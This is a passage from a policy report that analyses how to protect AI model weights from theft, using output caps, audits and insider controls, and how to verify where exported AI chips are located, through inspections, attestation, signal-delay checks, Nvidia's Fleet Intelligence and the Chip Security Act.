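The last row is the least certain. Brown and colleagues restored a compressed model to nearly its original performance at the 16-fold level, but that model had only 1.5 billion parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals. That measurement suggests that larger models compress better, but it doesn't prove that the compressed model would work. Still, a developer that sets a cap assuming a thief needs the full terabyte could overestimate its margin many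 times over.

A cap that allowed for the worst case would have to be about 5 kilobits a second, so that 20 gigabytes would take a year to send. At roughly 3 kilobytes for a page of 500 words, that is about 18,000 pages a day, enough for 1,800 people who each read ten. That limit might suit a model that a company uses only for its own research. It would be far too low for a public service with a million such readers, who would receive 30 gigabytes a day, more than the whole compressed model. A cap high enough for that service would slow a thief down only if monitoring also limited how much of the traffic the thief could use.

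These numbers help explain why RAND's specialists argued heatedly about output limits, which some called incredibly useful and others called ineffective and harmful to customers. The two groups may have had different services in mind. Developers can also ease this trade-off by compressing answers and setting a lower cap, since text usually compresses better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and proposes that the most capable model only answer short questions from a weaker one, which would then write the full reply for the customer. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

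Partial theft is harder to assess. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth much less than the whole, which is probably true of a random half of the file, but their results show that a thief doesn't need an exact copy. Some secrets are also far smaller than the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a new training method can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which a cap on network traffic can't prevent. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a thief who learns the methods can build a comparable model with less computing power.

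A cap also doesn't stop an insider from carrying the file out of the building, since a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The draft SL5 standard would even require large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media, whose safety depends on the people who hold the media and the keys. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people together in the most sensitive areas, with background checks and interviews for anyone who enters unescorted. But they doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

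### What a periodic audit adds

Continuous safeguards can stop working without anyone noticing. An engineer may switch off the approval rule to meet a deadline, or a former employee's account may stay open. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. Intruders got in through a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, although its maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. A thorough audit of staff devices could have found the old version.

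How much an audit helps depends on how quickly safeguards fail. Suppose a safeguard has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any month, and the failure goes unnoticed until the next audit or test. On average, the safeguard would be out of order about 25 per cent of the time with annual audits and about 2.5 per cent of the time with monthly automatic tests.

Annual audits become more useful when a developer has several layers of defence. If each layer is out of order a quarter of the time, independently of the others, two layers will be down together about 6 per cent of the time, and four layers about 0.4 per cent. Real layers often share a weakness, such as one administrator account that can disable all of them. Looking for shared weaknesses is a good use of an auditor's time, because testing each layer separately would miss them.

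An audit is much less likely to reveal a past theft. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone finds them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has already copied the weights, and that an audit would reveal such a theft one time in ten. A clean report then lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent.

A developer audited against its own policy can pass by changing the policy. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders in 2025 was public and may have realistically described what its defences could do, but an auditor who checked compliance before and after would have applied an easier test the second time. An audit against RAND's levels would make such changes visible, though RAND did not design the levels as a compliance regime.

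The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has rules for outside review of the company's risk reports. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, has had the power to request such a review and to approve the reviewers. Management therefore has less control over who the reviewers are than factories in Gujarat had over their auditors before the audit reform there. However, reviewers may read a risk report without testing the systems it describes, and they would learn more about a cap on outgoing data by trying to exceed it than by reading about it.

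### Audit duties in Europe, Illinois and Washington

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against theft. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, and must restrict access to unreleased weights and encrypt them. Like the former American control on weights, the code exempts models weaker than one the public can already download.

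The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it issued information requests that month. Such a request can reveal that a company has no rules on access, but without follow-up tests the Commission can't easily tell whether engineers ignore the rules that do exist. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is enough to give even a big developer a reason to prevent theft.

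Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so there are no results yet. How much the audits help protect weights will depend on whether auditors test the security controls themselves or only check that the company follows its published policy. On the assumptions above, a single control checked only once a year would be out of order for about three months of the year, so the law would do more good if it also led companies to test their controls continuously and show auditors the results.

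The White House accord of 29 September 2026 could bring in outside auditors sooner. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the accord, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. But it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, so a company that hires a lenient auditor, or none, risks only embarrassment. Gupta reports that Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that developers could do much more about security and "should frankly be required to".

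### Cost, secrecy and checklists

Strong security slows research. Rosen told the newspaper that isolating systems and limiting employees' access could delay the development of new models, and a developer that accepts this delay alone may fall behind its competitors. The draft SL5 standard might rule out training one model across several distant sites, because large transfers between enclaves would have to use physical media. Developers can reduce the delay by reserving the strictest measures for their most capable models and by preparing in advance what takes longest, such as buildings. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach the top level, which would move some of the burden from companies to the government. Binding rules for all large developers would also reduce the competitive disadvantage, at least among companies the rules cover.

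Secrecy is a more awkward problem, because an attacker could use a detailed audit report to find weaknesses, and each auditor with access is one more person who could leak or steal. But auditors don't need a copy of the weights. They can test the controls on site, under the same two-person rule as employees, and give the full report only to the company and a regulator. The public could still learn who did the audit, which attackers it considered, how many serious faults it found and whether the company has fixed them. At present, the public has no way to tell whether the anonymous ratings or a company's objection to them is right.

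Security specialists also worry that companies will satisfy a checklist without becoming safer. RAND warned that a framework that is too prescriptive can distract a company from its own particular weaknesses. For example, a company might buy the required monitoring software but have nobody to answer its alerts at night. Auditors can counter this by testing results instead of paperwork. At SL4, RAND recommends regular automatic and manual attempts to get weights out of the company's own systems. An audit team could do this with a worthless file the size of the model and record how much gets out before someone intervenes. A hardware cap is especially suitable for such a test because the auditor can measure the connection's speed directly.

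## Ways to verify where chips are, and how they compare

An auditor can't prove that nobody has copied a file of model weights, but can establish whether a particular chip is in a particular building. This is hard to do for hundreds of thousands of chips abroad, where BIS has only about a dozen officers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. Most would leave much of the work to exporters or private auditors.

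### Visits, cameras and recalled chips

On a visit, the inspector picks a random sample of chips and compares their serial numbers with a list. The Super Micro case involved replica servers, so inspectors also have to establish that the chips are real. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors check that the equipment runs and examine labels for tampering. Inspectors would also compare their hosts' credentials with names submitted in advance, because one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

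Attestation is the most reliable test of a chip's identity. Each advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key, which it can use to produce a signature that no other chip could. A replica doesn't have this key, even if its label is convincing. But the inspector has to power up the chip for attestation, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening many chips by their labels, then using attestation to confirm the results.

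Auditors can inspect a data centre by video instead of travelling to it, either by watching fixed cameras or by directing a member of staff who walks through with a camera. The main danger is fake footage, which AI can now generate live. To detect it, the auditor can ask staff, without warning, to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras can carry a digital certificate, and each can stand in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other's footage.

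An agency could also pick serial numbers at random and give each chip's owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or trade office, where staff would check it and return it. Data centres already swap out faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, about 0.45 per cent a year needed replacing. However, a smuggler who could quickly find the right chip in China might still meet the deadline, because a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours.

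| Method | Main cost | Access needed | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Officers' time and travel | Invasive | High | Staged equipment |
| Fixed cameras | Secure cameras and people to watch them | Relatively invasive, during setup | Medium | Fake video |
| Guided video tour | Auditors' time | Relatively invasive | Medium | Fake video |
| Random return of chips | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies | Relatively invasive | High | Swapped serial numbers |
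| Signal delay (explained below) | $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | Not invasive | High | No information about chips that are switched off |

Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement, not on trials. A "high" rating means that state-backed buyers, shell companies and brokers would all find the method hard to evade. That rating seems generous for on-site inspection, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared replicas for two audits. It also seems generous for signal delay, because a smuggler can avoid the check by never connecting the chip.

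### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector doesn't need to look at every chip. Suppose that a share f of the chips on a list is missing. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − f, so all n chips in a random sample are present with probability (1 − f)^n. To have a chance c of finding at least one missing chip, the inspector needs a sample of

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f),

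rounded up to a whole number.

| Share of chips missing | Sample for 95% confidence | Sample for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, 59 random checks give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the site should have 5,000 chips or 100,000. Large diversions are easy to detect this way. If the roughly 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips that Nvidia did not catalogue were really missing, a random sample of seven would have had a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But someone who diverts ten chips out of 10,000 has about a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection in a random sample of 299.

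The inspector also has to spread the sample across the site. Smugglers usually move whole servers, so checking all 64 chips in eight servers gives little more information than checking one chip in each.

A single missing chip doesn't prove diversion, because it may be out for repair. If 0.45 per cent of chips fail each year and each failed chip is away for four weeks, a sample of 299 has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. The inspector would need repair records or a second sample before accusing anyone.

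The formula works only if the list of chips is complete. An inspector who samples from the operator's own inventory won't discover a chip that the operator left off it. BIS can't easily supply a better list, because its licence and export records show total shipments over time, not what is at a site now. Most companies don't have to keep inventory logs for BIS, though data centres in one programme for approved buyers must keep them and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of serial numbers and owners. BIS would need help from other governments to cover resales between foreign companies.

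The serial numbers must be genuine too. If 5 per cent of the chips are missing but convincing replicas replace half of those, inspectors can detect only the other half, and the sample they need rises from 59 to 119. If every missing chip has a replica that passes the check, no sample is large enough. Attestation solves this problem as long as nobody can copy the keys.

### Timing a chip's reply

A chip that can sign messages can also help show where it is. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this takes. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* described such schemes as the most promising way to verify location.

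Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of fibre between the landmark and the chip. A chip that replies over fibre in 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Johor, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Johor. A fast reply lets officials "rule out that the chip is further away", as Grunewald told Transformer for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A slow reply proves much less, because congestion or an indirect route could have delayed it.

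The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres in Johor it is in, or whether it is just across the strait in Singapore.

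Smugglers have several ways to cheat. Internet connections are slower and less regular than light in a straight fibre, so whoever runs the check must allow some extra time. A smuggler with a fast private line could use that allowance to make a chip seem closer than it is. The smuggler could also break into a landmark and change its measurements. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, warns that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by differences in its hardware instead, and in small-scale tests they re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

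Developers have built a prototype for H100 chips. Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary and report no error rates for it and no results against anyone trying to cheat. The prototype shows that existing chips can take part in such a check, but not how well the check would work against a smuggler. The firmware would cost less than $1 million, and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher annual figure is less than the price of five B300 servers on China's grey market.

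Landmarks can time a chip's replies only when the chip is switched on and connected to a network that reaches them. A chip in a crate can't reply, and a buyer in China can keep a smuggled chip off any such network. Landmarks might therefore never have recorded a location for the Super Micro servers.

But the missing replies would have been informative. If every chip had to answer within 60 days of delivery, the servers that allegedly left in April and May 2025 would have been overdue by the end of July, before either audit. A deadline would also flag honest companies whose buildings weren't ready. Those companies could show the boxed chips to an inspector, who would have to power up a few.

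### What Nvidia has released

Nvidia already offers a program with some of these functions, called Fleet Intelligence. It presented the program in December 2025 as a voluntary tool for monitoring chips and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install open-source software that sends readings from their servers to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program works with the H100's generation of chips and the two that followed, but only the two newer generations support its attestation feature. It estimates location partly from network delays.

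In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring the program from cloud companies in South-East Asia that wanted to become official partners, according to *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report. On 30 November it announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. Nvidia gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties. The program covers more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone has reportedly imported.

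*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that a data centre that wants to hide something can switch the software off. A sudden gap in the readings would be a warning only if somebody was watching for it. At the time of the first requirement, the program did not send chips' locations to Nvidia automatically. TechRadar describes the later requirement as letting Nvidia verify identities and locations during BIS inspections. If Nvidia checks the locations only during inspections, the program makes inspectors much harder to fool but does not provide continuous enforcement.

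### A radio inside the chip's package

Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip to avoid the owner's software and the internet's irregular delays. A licensed phone company or another independent operator would run a private 5G base station at each approved data centre, and the chip would respond through that station.

They simulated the system on ordinary 5G and on a faster service for time-critical uses. The table compares the fastest honest reply with the slowest reply the system would accept, a limit that 99.9 per cent of honest replies meet. Multiplying the difference by 100 kilometres per millisecond gives a rough estimate of how far away a chip could be without detection if a smuggler relayed its signals.

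| | Ordinary 5G | Faster 5G service |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply | 17.1 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Slowest accepted reply | 56.4 ms | 5.7 ms |
| Estimated distance a relay could hide | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Distance at which the system rejected every relayed reply | 2,000 km | 300 km |

In this simulation, even ordinary 5G would expose a relay from Shenzhen to Johor. The faster service matters more for any data centres near China, for example in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the border. Repeated checks help at these distances. Within 1,000 checks, the system flagged all 20 relayed chips when the simulated relay was 100 kilometres long, and 14 when it was 50 kilometres long.

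Under the design, a chip would also receive short-lived permission to run each time it passed a check, and would pause if it failed one. Rajaraman and colleagues rejected a permanent lock because about one honest reply in 1,000 arrives too late. In their test, such a lock would have disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks.

All of these results come from simulations of a single chip on a network with no other traffic. A real site might have thousands of chips, and the simulator lacked some features of the faster service. The design also needs new hardware, so it can't help with chips that Nvidia has already sold.

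### Letting an alarm choose the visit

An automatic check can be useful even if smugglers sometimes defeat it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that early signs of suspicious activity would let BIS act faster and choose its targets better. Avellar and Grunewald recommend constantly checking signal delay first, then using video or a visit when something looks wrong.

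Invented figures show how much difference this could make. Suppose that 1,000 data centres hold controlled chips, 20 of them divert some, and BIS can make 100 visits a year. If it picks sites at random, a diverter has a 10 per cent chance of a visit. Now suppose that an automatic check flags 80 per cent of diverters and 5 per cent of honest sites. BIS visits all 65 flagged sites and 35 of the others at random. A diverter then has about an 81 per cent chance of a visit.

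If every visit exposed the diversion and led to punishment, the loss needed to deter a diverter would fall from nine times the gain to about a quarter of it. If staging fooled half of the inspectors, the required loss would fall from 19 times the gain to 1.5 times. The 35 random visits are still worthwhile, because a diverter who learned to avoid the alarm would otherwise face no inspections.

### Places that nobody declared

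Inspectors can also fail because they look only where they are told to. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same complex. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the agency's mechanical routine of checking one facility at a time. The agency later began to assess each country as a whole, using many kinds of information about its nuclear capabilities. For chips, this could include loan files and warranty records, like those that exposed the Blackwell rack in Shanghai.

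Undeclared data centres are easy to find only if they are large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) studies this problem for international agreements on AI. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or similar equipment that is unusual on a building of 2,000 square metres. Satellites can therefore find most such sites if nobody tries to hide them. One program for recognising data centres in images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

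A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 if their operators deliberately concealed them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled. These would fill 66 sites of 10,000 or 660 sites of 1,000, so buyers could keep all of them in buildings that satellites would probably miss.

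Size also doesn't help identify diverted chips in China, where data centres are legal and their cooling towers look the same whether the chips are from Nvidia or Huawei. Satellite images are more useful in countries such as Malaysia, where an inspector can use them to compare a buyer's order with its building instead of relying on leases, which may be false.

### Private auditors, informants and sellers

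BIS could increase the number of inspections by accrediting private export auditors, though no such system exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS keep a list of approved auditors and give them a standard report form. The auditors could inspect sites and check whether exporters had properly investigated who owned their customers. An exporter might avoid the ownership audit by not reporting a suspicious customer, so BIS would automatically compare the reports with its shipment records. Accreditation would let BIS remove a lenient auditor, but it wouldn't by itself eliminate the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their auditors.

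Auditors could also examine who uses the chips, which a location check can't reveal. They would compare a cloud company's bills with its records of which customers used which machines. Such records can show whether a data centre has exceeded the November rule's limit on computing power for Chinese companies. A customer could still spread its work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information.

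Informants may know about a diversion long before any auditor does. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines BIS collects because of their information. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, credible reports would have to trigger an investigation within 60 days, and employers could not dismiss or harass people for making them. The bill then went to the House.

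Someone who exposed a case like Applied Materials, which settled for $252 million, could have received $25 million to $76 million. But if BIS could collect only $50,000 from a front company, the informant would get at most $15,000. So the rewards would appeal mainly to employees of large companies, such as compliance staff whose managers overrule them. Members of small smuggling networks would have much less reason to come forward.

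Location data would make it easier to prove that a seller knew about a diversion, because a seller whose system showed a customer's chips in Shenzhen couldn't claim ignorance. But that gives sellers a reason not to collect the data, and deliberate ignorance is hard to prove when nobody is required to check locations. Congress could instead make exporters pay for every chip that fails a location check, regardless of what they knew. Exporters would then choose customers more carefully, but they might also refuse honest new customers.

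### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of check a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. On 13 November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed it among three chip bills that the Senate might add to the annual defence bill. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cited unnamed people who said congressional leaders had agreed to include all three. Congress had not yet passed the final defence bill, so the Act was not law, and the committee vote was its last confirmed step.

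The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The original bill allowed 180 days, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The Act would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. This requirement would give sellers less reason to stay silent about diversion.

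The Chip Security Act would not necessarily lead to continuous enforcement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a passage that lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the permitted mechanisms, so the department could satisfy the Act with occasional inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, part of a campaign for the bill, defends the audit option as necessary for data centres without an internet connection. The department could address both points by allowing audits only at such sites and making them unannounced.

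### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm his account. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that the requirements can be met, because it publicly commits the company to checking locations, but it doesn't show that the checks would stop a determined smuggler.

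Nvidia also says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, which criminals or foreign governments might find. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Act can't be read as requiring a kill switch or anything else that limits how a chip works. The department therefore couldn't use the Act to require the 5G design, which pauses chips that fail a check. But Nvidia has some reason to expect further demands. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each chip to verify a licence before connecting.

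A simple location check needs only the chip's identity and a timed reply, not the customer's data. The firmware that sends the reply could still contain a flaw, and every chip with that firmware would share it. Independent testing and published code would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

Location records are sensitive because they reveal how many chips a company has and where, which competitors and intelligence services would like to know. The Act's supporters answer that companies would prove their chips' locations themselves, without direct government tracking. An independent auditor could also keep the detailed records and tell BIS only which chips had failed the location check.

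China has also raised the security objection. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials have an interest in promoting domestic chips, but their concern is understandable, since few governments would want a foreign power to receive regular signals from their computers. For lawful sales to China, the United States could accept audits instead, though Beijing has often delayed them.

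Tracking could also reduce Nvidia's sales if foreign customers lost trust in American technology. CSIS raises this possibility but doesn't estimate how large the loss would be. Nvidia has fewer sales to lose in China, where it has told investors to expect no revenue, but buyers elsewhere could turn to Huawei. Nvidia evidently considers the risk acceptable for neoclouds, although it announced its requirement just before Congress questioned its chief executive about smuggling.

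Nvidia argues that the diversion found so far is insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power. A random check could help settle the dispute. If 3 per cent of exported chips were missing, a sample of 299 would include about nine of them, and the chance of finding none would be roughly one in 9,000. BIS would first need a complete register of exported chips to sample from.
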